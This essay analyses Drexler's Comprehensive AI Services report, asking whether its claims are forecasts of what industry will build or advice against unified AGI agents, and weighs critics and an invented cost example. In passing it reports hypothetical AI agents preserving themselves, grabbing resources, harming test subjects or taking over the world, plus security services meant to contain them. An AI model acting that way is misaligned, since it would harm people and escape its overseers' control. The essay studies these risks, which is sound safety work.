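# Comprehensive AI Services: a forecast of what industry would build, or advice on what it need not build?

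## What did Drexler's report on Comprehensive AI Services claim?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of the form that very capable artificial intelligence could take. In this model, general intelligence is a growing pool of AI systems rather than a single machine. Each system does a job for somebody, and one of the jobs is to build new systems of the same kind. Drexler (2019) set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* and used it to argue that a self-improving, general-purpose artificial agent, the focus of much of the earlier thinking about superintelligence, would add nothing that people badly needed.

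### Where the report came from

K. Eric Drexler was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had chaired his doctoral committee. Drexler traces one argument in the report, on how to get trustworthy answers from untrusted AI systems, to a conversation with Minsky around 1990.

Drexler first released the report as a series of Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in reply to discussions among people who worked on AI safety. FHI published the collection in January 2019, the same month he presented the model at a workshop in Puerto Rico with a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). It still reads as a collection, with forty loosely connected sections, most of them titled with a full sentence, and Drexler admits in the preface that he made only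 a modest effort to harmonise his terms. He was writing when the field's showpieces were translation systems and Go programs. OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after the report came out, as he recalls in a later retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*.

Drexler was responding to a picture of the future whose best-known statement was *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked alongside him at FHI, according to Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review*. The picture goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the version that came to dominate discussions of risk, a single system improves itself until its abilities far exceed those of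 humans, and then pursues its goals in the world with nobody able to match it.

Two ideas from Bostrom make the picture frightening. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to preserve itself, gather resources and improve its own mind. Minsky's example was a machine that aims only to play the best possible chess and therefore turns everything within reach into chess-playing hardware.

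Drexler accepts both ideas but draws a different conclusion from the first. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then a superintelligent system can serve a small goal that ends when the job is done. For such a job, pursuing long-term survival or extra resources would be wasted effort. On his reading, instrumental convergence applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, and he thinks essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, limited in both.

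### Services and agents

For Drexler, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another piece of software. Services typically deliver bounded results for a task, using bounded resources, in bounded time, and LessWrong's glossary makes those limits the definition. Neither definition describes how the system works internally. Drexler took this approach from software engineering, where a programmer specifies what a component must do and leaves open how it does it. Very different systems can therefore provide a service, including agents.

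Drexler contrasts services with the artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent. By this he means a single system with general abilities that changes itself, so the same system both develops new capabilities and uses them. It is opaque to the people around it, and it pursues, or tends to pursue, open-ended goals in the world. The report's argument concerns systems with all of these features, and may not apply to a system with only some of them.

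A task-focused agent also plans and acts, but its builders made it for a bounded task. Drexler counts such agents as services and expects the pool of services to produce them. The glossary entry that Sotala (2020) edited likewise lists episodic reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from reward over runs that end, among the services.

People now also use "unified agent" for a looser notion that has no name in the report. They mean one general model that plans and acts across many kinds of task, often for hours or days. Such a model has the breadth of an AGI agent, but it need not rewrite itself, and its users may give it goals with a definite end.

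Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. The system receives a sentence, translates it, and the episode ends. He does not regard such a system as an agent in any conventional sense, though it can use almost unlimited knowledge. Google had trained its neural translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs. One version handled twelve language pairs and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models with the same 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would make a translator better still. Drexler argues that a system could apply all this knowledge, even at a superintelligent level, to the next sentence without having any aim beyond translating it.

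The self-driving car is different because Drexler calls it an agent. It perceives, plans and acts among people. But it is still a product that performs a task, and it does not learn the way an individual driver does. Drexler notes that Tesla was producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and that their experience went back to a central development process that could improve the software for all of them. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with this. N cars need only 1/N of the time to collect a given amount of experience, and each car's share of the training cost falls to 1/N. The developers can also test a new version before it reaches any car.

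The third case is the agent of the classic picture, which could translate and drive, and would rewrite itself to get better at both in pursuit of some open-ended goal. Drexler calls such agents potential, and potentially dangerous, products of AI development, and he warns that a mature pool of services would make them easier to build. But he denies that AI development needs one as a working part. All three cases are therefore possible products, and two of them are agents. He also cautions that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, which makes any later scoring harder.

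### How the pool becomes comprehensive

In his slides, Drexler builds the model from a series of simple questions. AI systems come from research and development, and research and development is "a bunch of tasks to automate". The tasks described in the report include devising training algorithms, constructing benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. For applications, they include consulting users, building prototypes, testing them and monitoring how they behave after release. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires universal competence.

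Drexler argues that the tasks of AI research will be automated one at a time. If advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, step by step, and the parts of AI research that people still do by hand are human tasks, then AI will make it possible to automate those too. The deduction is valid but almost trivial, because the first premise already contains the conclusion, and the deduction doesn't support that premise. The more substantive claim is that automation will happen step by step. Drexler could point to work from 2017 in which programs tuned the settings of a training run, discovered better training algorithms and designed network architectures. People still had to define the space in which the programs searched, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. Even so, partial automation makes it faster to test new ideas, including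 ideas about automation.

Next, automated research yields new services. If a client wants a system that can design spacecraft, on Drexler's account one service interprets the request, another proposes ways to meet it, and others ask the client for clarification, build and test the candidate, monitor it in use and upgrade it. The new system then joins the pool of available services. The services that helped build it are also products of AI development, so the same process can improve them. This is recursive improvement, the feature that made the classic picture alarming, but here the improvement happens across a whole community of tools, as in human research now, and no single tool has to modify itself.

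The last step, which gives the model its name, is to argue that the pool of services is generally intelligent. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and a pool that can build whatever service is missing has that ability, even if no single system in it does. In the slides, he writes that "Automated service development is general intelligence" and remarks that the C in CAIS plays the same role as the G in AGI. The report qualifies "comprehensive" with "asymptotically", meaning that coverage keeps growing towards the full range of tasks. It gives no timetable, and Drexler says that the model doesn't depend on any assumption about how fast or in what order tasks are automated.

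A complete pool of AI services would include the service of coordinating all the others behind what Drexler calls a "seamless interface", so a user might well talk to something that looks like one assistant. That appearance would be weak evidence about how the system is built. Because the pool is comprehensive by definition, Drexler can say that anyone who credits an AGI agent with services beyond the pool's scope has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as infeasible. This is logically fair, but it means the real dispute is over whether people can assemble such a pool out of bounded parts.

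### Development kept apart from the product

Drexler separates the process that develops an AI system from the system that people use. This separation is ordinary engineering practice, and it is the sharpest difference between CAIS and the classic picture. He observes that an online translator has no reason to contain the equipment of an AI laboratory.

Drexler supports separating learning from competence by noting that the word "intelligence" refers to both. We call a child intelligent for the ability to learn and an expert intelligent for competence. In people the two grow together, so we rarely notice that they differ. But an expert who lost the ability to form new long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and we would still consider that expert intelligent. Software routinely separates the two, since a training process does the learning and can produce a fixed system that does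 the work.

Separating the developer from the product has several practical advantages. Developers can put far more data and computing power into building a system than any single use of it would justify, and they can pool the experience of every copy. Most importantly, they can test a stable product, made for a known purpose, before they release it. Drexler describes this arrangement as "stable systems build stable systems". An AGI agent lacks these advantages because it is both the developer and the product, and it keeps changing.

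Drexler concedes that builders can merge the two levels, and that having the means of control prevents neither accidents nor abuse. His example is a learning system with read and write access to the internet and a single instruction to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts.

### What follows for AGI agents

Early in the report Drexler lists three propositions that he describes as controversial at the time of writing.

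- AGI agents have no natural part to play in the development of general AI capabilities. This rests on the loose structure of research: if no task in it needs universal competence, a universally competent agent is a strange tool to bring to it.
- AGI agents would offer no unique and substantial value as providers of general AI services. The pool can already build any service that a client asks for, including agents for particular jobs.
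- Security services based on AI could safely hold later AGI agents in check, even superintelligent ones.

The third depends on the order of events. Drexler expects powerful services to arrive before AGI agents, or at least thinks they readily could. People would then have time to stage contests between simulated attackers and defenders, and to give the defence a large advantage in resources. In Bostrom's terms, an agent has a "superpower" only if its abilities in some field substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. A highly intelligent agent that arrived after these preparations might therefore have no superpowers.

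The report's most often quoted claim is the title of section 12, "AGI agents offer no compelling value". Drexler argues there that we value AI systems for what they do for us, and that a general capacity to develop services can provide all of that without an AGI agent. The claim is narrower than it sounds today, because companies now use "agent" for almost any product in which a model plans, uses tools and works for a while without supervision. A program that spends a night repairing a software fault and then stops, with its model unchanged, has more in common with Drexler's self-driving car than with his AGI agent. He wrote himself that people "will want AI systems that plan and act in the world". Strong sales of agents therefore don't refute section 12, but they don't confirm it either, since a general model that will take on any job is quite unlike the narrow, purpose-built product he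 described.

In the slides, Drexler labels the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", which leaves it unclear what would show that he was wrong. The model could be read as a forecast that industry would build services rather than AGI agents, or as advice that industry need not build AGI agents. What companies built between 2024 and 2026 could disprove the forecast without undermining the advice, or the reverse.

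## Which of the report's statements are forecasts and which are recommendations?

Drexler opens Section 4 of his report by asking whether the services model describes how advanced AI applications will develop, or prescribes a way to avoid the classic risks of AGI agents. He answers that "Description and prescription are closely aligned", and spends the rest of the section explaining why.

The explanation starts with what developers were already doing when he wrote, which was building services that translated, steered cars, recognised faces and beat Go masters, with the help of other services such as automated architecture search (4.2). This approach can scale until the services cover nearly every task at a superintelligent level, including any useful work people might have wanted an AGI agent to do (4.3). It also makes safety easier, because a developer can have one service propose plans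 and a rival service criticise them, without needing a single powerful system that modifies itself (4.4). Guidelines that tell developers to keep to this approach could therefore make a safe outcome more likely without slowing anybody down (4.5).

Only the opening step reports facts that a reader in 2019 could have checked. The steps about scale and safety concern what developers can do, and the conclusion is advice, which Drexler hedges by saying that such guidelines "could improve" prospects. He does not say anywhere in section 4 that industry will stay with the pattern. In 4.1 he prescribes "deliberate adherence" to it, which would be unnecessary if industry were going to follow it anyway.

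The description and the prescription concern the same behaviour, but either can fail without the other. A doctor may notice that a patient walks to work and advise the patient to keep it up. If the patient then buys a car and drives instead, a prediction that the walking would continue was wrong, but the advice is as good as before.

### Four kinds of statement

The report's verbs are the best guide to what Drexler is claiming. Statements about what happens today are descriptions. "We can expect" and "will likely" introduce forecasts. "Can", "could" and "need not" introduce claims about what people could readily do, which leave open whether they will. Advice is rarer, and he usually words it as what guidelines should contain or what it would be wise to do.

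| Kind of statement | Section | What Drexler writes there |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 4.2 | AI development already uses AI services, such as architecture search |
| Description | 15.4 | Researchers build fairly narrow systems and combine them into broader ones |
| Forecast | 10.4 | People's work in AI development will shift from technical implementation to describing tasks and judging results |
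| Forecast | 27.7 | Senior decision makers will probably choose to keep their authority |
| Forecast | 33.2 | Superintelligent-level capabilities will probably emerge from step-by-step automation of research |
| Forecast | 33.3 | Capacity for AI research will spread widely, beyond any single system |
| Possibility claim | 11.1 | Advances that would make AGI agents possible could go into comprehensive services and stable, task-focused agents instead |
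| Possibility claim | 32.2 | General capabilities at a superintelligent level can come before AGI agents |
| Advice | 4.5 | Guidelines that prescribe the services model could make a safe path likelier |
| Advice | 28.6 | It would be wise to avoid general problems of value alignment until somebody solves them |
| Advice | 36 | Interim guidelines should build on the good practice that developers already follow |

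The forecasts that bear on AGI agents concern four subjects: specialisation, products, research and authority.

Drexler forecasts that advanced AI will consist of, or draw on, many differentiated components (15.1). A self-driving car that talks to its passengers would have separate components for vision, planning and speech, and he extends the principle to systems that would design and manage space transport (15.4). He restates a version of this forecast in 17.4 by asking why anyone would expect a compelling advantage from training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks.

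Drexler forecasts that developers will mostly make systems for particular jobs. He expects them to use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to develop "focused systems" (17.1), and finds it "difficult to envision" that they would hand all of biomedical research to a generic system as a single task (28.3).

Drexler argues that all research and development moves from general principles to complex systems fitted to particular circumstances, and that automation "seems unlikely to obliterate" this structure (10.3). Machines would take over the existing tasks piece by piece, and people could still take part in any role.

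The forecast about authority rests on a prediction of what people in power will want, while the other three rest on the trends of 2016 to 2018 and on Drexler's view of how technical work divides into tasks. He accepts that competition will push people to give machines control of fast, tactical decisions, such as missile guidance and high-frequency trading. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader loses little by choosing among them, even quickly and on instinct. Handing over the choice would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", for instance by more powerful people who have stopped trusting them.

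In section 33.3, Drexler forecasts that no single system will ever hold more AI capability than the world outside it. This doesn't mean that many companies will share the lead, since in section 34 he allows that rapid progress with proprietary tools could leave one organisation far ahead.

The advice in section 36 is mild, and none of it is against building an AGI agent. Drexler says interim guidelines should explain why current research is safe, and should place "little burden" on researchers. He wants them to encourage developers to explore families of related systems to learn how they behave, test systems for bounded tasks before release, and keep their designs modular, all practices he already saw around him. He concedes that the absence of serious present danger "sets a low bar" for such guidelines.

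In section 28, Drexler comes closest to advising against building AGI agents. The section takes up the worry that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap human test subjects because its builders had not ruled this out. Drexler answers that biomedical research is a large collection of jobs, from modelling biological systems to allocating money, that different systems could do, and that the law already requires human oversight of much of it. He sees "no clear technical advantages" in giving the whole task to an AGI agent, and concludes that until people solve the general problems of aligning a machine with human values, they would be wise to avoid those problems. Read strictly, this is advice about which problems to take on, and the reader has to infer the advice not to build AGI agents.

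Much of the remaining advice is for people who study AI safety. At the end of section 12 Drexler asks them to give CAIS models "substantial and arguably predominant weight", and elsewhere he wants them to look beyond agents that maximise a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). These recommendations are about how to think, and a company could build anything without going against them.

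Whether industry should follow the advice depends on two claims. The feasibility claim is that bounded services can do the work with no loss of speed or quality. The safety claim is that systems built this way avoid the classic risks of agents. Neither is a forecast of what industry will choose. Both could be true even if every company abandoned services, although the companies' reasons would be worth knowing.

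### "Will (or readily could)"

Drexler uses the phrase "will (or readily could)" in at least seven places, and statements that contain it don't sort cleanly into forecasts and recommendations. In the title sentence of section 29, he writes that the world "will (or readily could)" have general intelligence in the form of services before it has AGI agents. He repeats the phrase in 29.1 and 29.3. He also applies it to the growth of today's services to a superintelligent level (32.2), the development of advanced agents in a world that already has safer systems (14.3), and the conditions that stop AI systems from colluding (30.4).

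The phrase uses "or" to join a forecast to a claim about what is possible, so it holds if either half is true. Since anything that will happen can happen, the forecast adds very little to what the whole sentence asserts. Suppose a company builds an AGI agent while the pool of services is still patchy. The forecast is then wrong, but Drexler's sentence is still correct if the company could easily have used the same technology to fill out the pool. He argues in section 11 that it could, and that argument supports the phrase wherever he uses it, even if the forecast is wrong.

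The wording in Section 3.6 is even odder. Drexler writes that "we can expect" services as different as translation, aircraft design and computer security to be things that developers "will or readily could" build as distinct systems. Expecting that developers could build something does not predict whether they will. A hurried reader will take the passage as a prediction of many separate systems, though it may not be one.

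The phrase makes more sense as a reply to the view that AGI agents are practically unavoidable than as a forecast, where it would look evasive. In 12.2, Drexler gives two reasons people had offered for that view. Self-improving AI might generate such agents almost automatically, or the agents might be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. To answer this view, he only has to show that there is a workable alternative, not that the world will take it.

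The titles of the report's forty sections fit this purpose. Ten contain the word "can", as in "Risky AI can help develop safe AI", and three contain "need not". Only the title of section 33, "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed", contains "will", and it concerns whether people could confine most of the world's AI capability in one place. No title contains a prediction about the choice between services and AGI agents.

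Even so, some of the report's claims can't be read as statements about what is possible. The claims about senior decision makers in 27.7 and the roles of human developers in 10.4 aren't qualified by "could". The forecast about where superintelligent capabilities will come from is qualified only by "likely".

### Drexler expected people to build AGI agents

In 12.10, which closes the section on why AGI agents offer no compelling value, Drexler writes that AGI will probably "be realized unless actively prevented", because of the widespread desire to fulfil an old dream. He therefore did not believe the simplest version of the forecast reading, that industry will build services and nobody will build AGI agents.

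Earlier, in section 12.3, he expects people to work on AGI agents partly out of scientific curiosity and partly because they have long wanted to build them. He thinks military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare are stronger drives, but that these "do not in themselves call for such agents". On this account, most of the money would go to other work.

Section 14.8 does not fit this division of motives so well. There Drexler worries about the "possibility (or likelihood)" that people will build highly adaptive agents to pursue open-ended goals in the world, and his example is a money-maximiser. Somebody who builds one is acting on a strong economic motive. He calls the problems this raises "particularly difficult" and does not discuss them further. If people are likely to build such agents, then at least one economic motive does call for something close to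 an AGI agent, contrary to what 12.3 suggests.

Drexler can consistently hold that AGI agents offer no compelling value and that people will build them anyway. His remaining forecast is that AGI agents will "follow rather than lead" the use of superintelligent-level AI on the world's problems (14.3). He expects this because services develop incrementally from existing automation, whereas AGI agents would need conceptual breakthroughs, first to build them and then to use them safely (12.9). This order also matters to his security argument, since a defence against later AGI agents would have little purpose if nobody were ever going to build any.

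The Afterword states the forecast most plainly. Drexler writes that, whatever one thinks about the eventual arrival of advanced, increasingly general agents, "we should expect" to see diverse services at a superintelligent level before them. He calls this "a robust conclusion" and omits the earlier qualifier "or readily could". He adds that, during the two years he spent writing the report, researchers continued to automate their own work "as the R&D-automation/AI-services model would predict". He is treating the model as a predictor here, though the continuation of a trend from 2016 to 2018 is a weak test of it.

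The Afterword's wording also affects how to score its forecast. Most of the report contrasts services with AGI agents, but the Afterword refers only to "advanced, increasingly general AI agents", which also describes the unified agents that companies now sell. Read literally, it commits Drexler to more than section 29 does, because it forecasts that services will reach a superintelligent level before general agents of any advanced kind. He may just have been varying his language, since he admits in the preface that his terms are uneven. But he singles out this forecast as robust, so it should be tested as he worded it.

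### How an early reviewer took it

In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), a blog review published the same month as the report, Peter McCluskey treats CAIS mainly as a proposal. He describes it as an attempt to lower the risk that the first AGI to pass some threshold conquers the world, and to put off the need for a permanent solution until people have more intelligence to apply to it.

McCluskey supports this reading by comparing CAIS to Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, the engineering of molecule-sized machines. Drexler first imagined such machines copying themselves. Concern about "grey goo", a runaway mass of self-copying machines, then led him to change his advice about what people should build, and he recommended tiny factories in which no single machine could replicate itself. McCluskey sees CAIS as the same move, with the "self" taken out of self-improvement.

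But McCluskey also finds that the proposal depends on a forecast. Drexler "seems to extrapolate current trends", he writes, implying that the first organisation to reach human-level AI will look like Google or OpenAI. Such a large company would probably be content with the rapid progress that services offer, and moderate concern about risk would keep it from trying something more dangerous. A poorly funded startup might be more willing to gamble on an AGI agent. McCluskey considers it plausible that responsible organisations will reach human-level AI well ahead of everyone else, but he calls this assumption one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

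He notices that Drexler's own section 40 weakens it. Drexler estimates there that a machine performing about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second probably equals or exceeds the raw computing capacity of a human brain. A machine of roughly that speed cost $150,000 in 2017. If software is what's missing and an ordinary laboratory can afford the hardware, more kinds of groups could build powerful AI, and the advice would have to persuade all of them.

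McCluskey proposes two tests, one of which is for the forecast about specialisation. He would expect a self-driving car to combine more than ten independently trained machine-learning modules if CAIS is broadly right, and fewer than ten if Drexler is wrong about modularity. He looked briefly for the answer and did not find it. Ten is an arbitrary threshold but a definite one, and Drexler offers no number of this kind for specialisation.

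His other test concerns the whole proposal. He says that if developers "need to switch to broad utility functions in order to compete", something is wrong with the CAIS paradigm and the risks are high. He uses "broad utility functions" to mean goals that reach far beyond the task at hand, such as pushing up a company's share price. If developers adopted such goals out of curiosity or carelessness, that would count against the forecast, but they would have to be unable to keep up without them to show that following the advice had always been a competitive disadvantage.

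McCluskey ends the review about 50 per cent confident that CAIS, together with normal vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. Drexler gives no such probability. The figure is most naturally read as a judgement of how well the plan would work, not of how likely anyone is to adopt it.

### The forecast inside the advice

In section 4, Drexler calls the match between description and prescription "fortunate", because people will adopt safety strategies more readily if those strategies go along with the momentum of AI development. This is hard to dispute as a general claim, since people resist rules less when they can carry on as they are.

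It helps his case, however, only if the momentum runs towards services and keeps doing so. The recommendation can be right even if the forecast is wrong, but it is easy to follow only if something like the forecast is true. The promise in section 36 that guidelines would place little burden on researchers depends on this too. McCluskey also counts in CAIS's favour that it is close enough to standard practice to take little work to attempt.

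If companies found that their customers preferred one general system that could take on any job, the report's claims about feasibility and safety might still hold, and so might the reasons for its advice. But following the guidelines would now mean giving up a product that competitors were selling. Drexler argues in section 12 that we should not expect this, because the practical incentives to build AGI agents are weak. He was not certain, though, and in section 15.6 he includes "Potential incentives to pursue alternative paths" and "Potential incentives to violate safety guidelines" among the subjects he thinks need further study.

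## If unified agents offer no decisive advantage, does it follow that nobody will build them?

Drexler's case that people have little practical reason to build AGI agents runs through sections 11 to 13 of his report. It comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People value AI systems for the services they deliver.
2. Any technology that could produce an AGI agent could more easily produce comprehensive services, including stable agents for bounded tasks.
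3. An AGI agent would therefore add no compelling value.

In section 12.3, Drexler lists things people might want from AI, from driving a car to disarming an opponent or writing a symphony. He writes that what matters in practice is the scope, quality and reliability of the services, and how much time, money and human effort it takes to get them. This is hard to dispute if "service" covers anything that somebody wants done. But because he counts human effort, an agent that does the same work with less supervision is the better product by his own measure.

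The premise about ease needs more support, which Drexler gives in section 11. In the classic story, a system becomes good at improving AI before it acquires the worldly skills it would need to seize power. Its developers then have a system that can build AI systems. They could have it rewrite its own code in a process they can't inspect, or they could use it to speed up ordinary development and inspect the results. Drexler thinks practical considerations favour ordinary development, because engineers already prefer separate parts that they can test. He doesn't expect oversight to slow them much either. The results of basic research do not act on the world directly, so people need not intervene often, and in applications, finding out what the client wants is already part of the job.

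He adds that optimisation would make such parts less ambitious, with "no spare time to daydream about world domination", because modelling anything beyond a component's one bounded task wastes resources.

In Section 13, Drexler argues that a single AGI agent would be complex. It would have to do everything that a research organisation and a full range of services do, and its goals would have to motivate every useful task and no harmful ones. Calling the system an "agent" makes this sound simple but doesn't remove any of the work. Drexler finds the rewards for combining all this in one system "difficult to see".

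Large language models have weakened this part of the argument, as Drexler acknowledged in his 2023 retrospective. They suggest how one system can have a broad range of abilities, which he thought significantly but not decisively undercut his point about complexity. He also wrote that general agentic systems might be more directly accessible than people had thought. If an AGI agent is no harder to build than the services, the premise can no longer include "more easily", which leaves only the weaker claim that services could do as well.

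### The missing premise

Neither premise is about what developers will do. To get a forecast from "no compelling value", Drexler would need to add that developers build only what gives a compelling advantage over the alternative. He never says this, and he can't have believed it without exceptions, since he expected people to build AGI agents unless somebody actively prevented it. But his milder forecast, that AGI agents will follow rather than lead, depends on a similar assumption, that most of the money and talent will go where the compelling advantage is.

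Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, took him to be forecasting demand. Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) summarizes Drexler as holding that there "won't be very much demand" for unified AIs that carry out large tasks on their own, because systems of services will do those tasks as well or better. Ngo revised parts of the summary after Drexler commented on drafts, but warned that he had probably still misrepresented Drexler in places.

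Drexler opens section 12 by denying that there is a compelling motive for a project that is "more difficult and potentially risky". Someone weighing the risk to the whole world should want a compelling reason before going ahead, but a customer choosing between two products needs only a slight preference. If the products are equally good, habit or fashion may decide.

### A buyer's choice

In this example with invented numbers, a company has a task it needs done many times, and it can buy either a set of bounded services or one unified agent. Both have the same price and do equally good work. With the services, an employee has to pass work from one to the next 10 times, at 3 minutes each, for a total of 30 minutes. With the agent, the employee only spends 10 minutes reviewing the work at the end. The employee's time costs $100 an hour, so the agent saves 20 minutes, or about $33, per task.

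The agent also adds a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the company 500 dollars. This raises the company's expected cost by 10 dollars, and it still comes out ahead. But the accident would also harm people outside the company. The full loss would be 2,000 dollars, so the full expected cost is 40 dollars.

| Dollars per task, agent compared with services | For the buyer | For everyone, buyer included |
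|---|---|---|
| Time saved | +33 | +33 |
| Extra expected loss from accidents | −10 | −40 |
| Net | +23 | −7 |

The company picks the agent, and society loses about 7 dollars each time. The company would keep choosing the agent until the extra chance of an accident reached about 6.7 per cent, but the choice is bad for society above about 1.7 per cent. A law that made the company pay for the whole loss would make the two thresholds equal, and the company would then choose the services.

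Competition makes this worse. If one company uses the agent and passes part of the 23 dollars on to its customers, its rivals, including those that would have preferred to be careful, must do the same or accept thinner margins. None of them has a compelling reason, in Drexler's sense, to use the agent, since the saving is modest and a wise planner who counted every cost would turn it down.

The buyer's agent need not rewrite itself and may stop when the task is done, so the example concerns a unified agent rather than an AGI agent. But the same gap between private and total cost would open for an AGI agent as soon as it saved its owner anything. The example also assumes that the services need ten handoffs. With five, they would take 15 minutes, the agent would save only about 8 dollars, and the buyer would choose the services without any legal pressure. How much supervision real services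 need, and how well they perform compared with agents, has to be measured.

### Tools that finish the job

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gives a reason to expect the saving to grow. He argues against Holden Karnofsky's 2011 proposal that AI should work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving a person to decide whether to take it. Branwen cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest remaining step limits how much a process can speed up. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole system more than twice as fast.

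To apply the law to the invented buyer, suppose the machine's work takes 90 minutes under either arrangement. The services then finish in 120 minutes and the agent in 100, a difference few customers would notice. If faster models cut the machine's work to 3 minutes, the services need 33 minutes and the agent 13. The employee's time hasn't changed, but its share of the services' total has risen from a quarter to nearly all.

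Human review may also become less useful as the machine improves. Branwen's evidence is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, less distinguished players let the program propose moves and picked among them. Branwen says that from around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This casts some doubt on Drexler's view that a leader loses little by choosing among excellent options, though chess is a poor model for strategic decisions, which rarely have an agreed score.

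Much of Branwen's essay, however, does not count against CAIS. He says people want to arrive without having to drive, not to get good advice about the route. But Drexler's services, which include self-driving cars, are allowed to act, and many of them complete the task. Branwen's economic argument counts against tools that only advise and against arrangements in which people must approve every step, but most of it does not apply to task-focused agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, claims that companies are making their AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. That does not count against CAIS either, since users may want the bounded agents that Drexler expected.

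Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. His short proof is that an agent can always decline to act and work as a tool instead, so it will do at least as well as a tool, and better where action helps. He notes that this requires enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon to make exploring worthwhile. His longer argument is that systems learn better when they can choose what to attend to, which data to train on and how to set up their own training.

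Drexler could accept nearly all of this and still distinguish the product from its development. In CAIS, one service can choose the training data and another can tune the settings, and the system that reaches the customer need not do either. He also thought language models supported this distinction, since they had shown that a system can learn a great deal without acting. Branwen's short proof that an agent contains the tool has a counterpart in CAIS, where a comprehensive pool of services contains any agent that somebody finds useful. Both claims are true more or less by definition, and neither can be used to predict what people will buy.

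### Where the natural boundaries fall

Ngo's objection does apply to task-focused agents, because it concerns breadth. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of the tasks they can do. If many services need similar faculties, he argues, it will probably be cheaper to put them in one system, especially if that system can learn new tasks quickly without retraining. He also doubts that hard tasks can be divided neatly among services. He gives the example of his own post, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on broad background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

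Ngo accepts that an advanced AI might consist of modules. But he thinks it would be uncompetitive to require people to specify the modules and their connections, or even to understand them, because systems that learned their own internal structure were already outperforming systems that people had designed.

Drexler suggests a reply in section 12.4, where he writes that no single service will need every ability, and that some abilities, such as knowledge of physical principles, are common to many tasks. Other services could call on a shared ability, which would avoid much of the duplication that worries Ngo. The translator in Drexler's favourite example also has very broad knowledge and a very narrow job. But something must decide which services to call, in what order and for what purpose. Ngo thinks this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and work over long periods, and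 it is much less clear to him that developers could keep it bounded. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case he says their real disagreement is about how competitive such an overseer would be.

He reduces the problem to a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Drexler's recommendation, as well as his forecast, therefore depends on a level of power for each service that avoids both problems.

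The economist Robin Hanson defended Drexler in his Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). According to Hanson, Drexler and his critics agree that the inside of a service is harder to see and control than the connections between services, but they differ over "lumps", groups of tasks that would be done much less efficiently if split up. Rohin Shah, one of the critics he quotes, expected services to come first, but also expected a monolithic agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

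Hanson thinks people who worry about AI repeat an old mistake about capitalism when they expect one great unstructured system. Marx and Engels expected each industry to fall to a monopolist and the monopolists to merge into a handful of giant firms. Economists have since studied why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Firms tend to do better making what needs close coordination with their main decisions, or what is hard to specify in a contract with an outsider. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars no longer think that unregulated firms would become huge. Hanson also points out that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of structure.

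The last observation doesn't answer Ngo, who had allowed for structure inside an AGI. A large company with departments is still one company. The make-or-buy rule can also support either side. Writing Ngo's essay clearly needs close coordination and is hard to specify in advance, so by Hanson's own principles it belongs inside a single system. The comparison with firms gives no reason to expect one agent to do everything, but it gives some reason to expect fairly large systems wherever the context is hard to hand over.

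Hanson also thinks that firm size depends partly on policy. Taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them favour large firms, and so do the fixed costs of complying with regulation. In the invented example, handoffs between services favour the unified agent in the same way. If each handoff took 1 minute instead of 3, the services would need 10 minutes of the employee's time, the same as the agent, and the buyer would prefer them because they are safer. Better connections between services could therefore achieve part of what Drexler's guidelines are meant to achieve.

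### Motives other than a better product

Drexler concedes that curiosity and ambition can lead people to build agents that no customer has asked for. In 2023 he observed that research groups aspired to build unitary superintelligent agents while warning of their dangers, and wrote that inertia, convenient anthropomorphism and "bragging rights" were not good justifications for increasing existential risk. That judgement is reasonable, but a forecast also has to account for agents that people build for bad reasons.

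Ngo suspects that researchers will also favour agents because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. Readers of his post found this argument weak. One replied that most of the researchers he knew thought about their systems far more concretely, even in reinforcement learning, the branch of the field most concerned with agents.

Wei Dai, a regular participant in online debates about AI risk, suggested a different motive in a comment on a summary of Drexler's report: many people might find it compelling to build an AGI agent quickly if doing so would let them take over the world before everyone else had prepared. This motive would remain even if services could eventually give everyone the same abilities, because the advantage depends on others lacking them.

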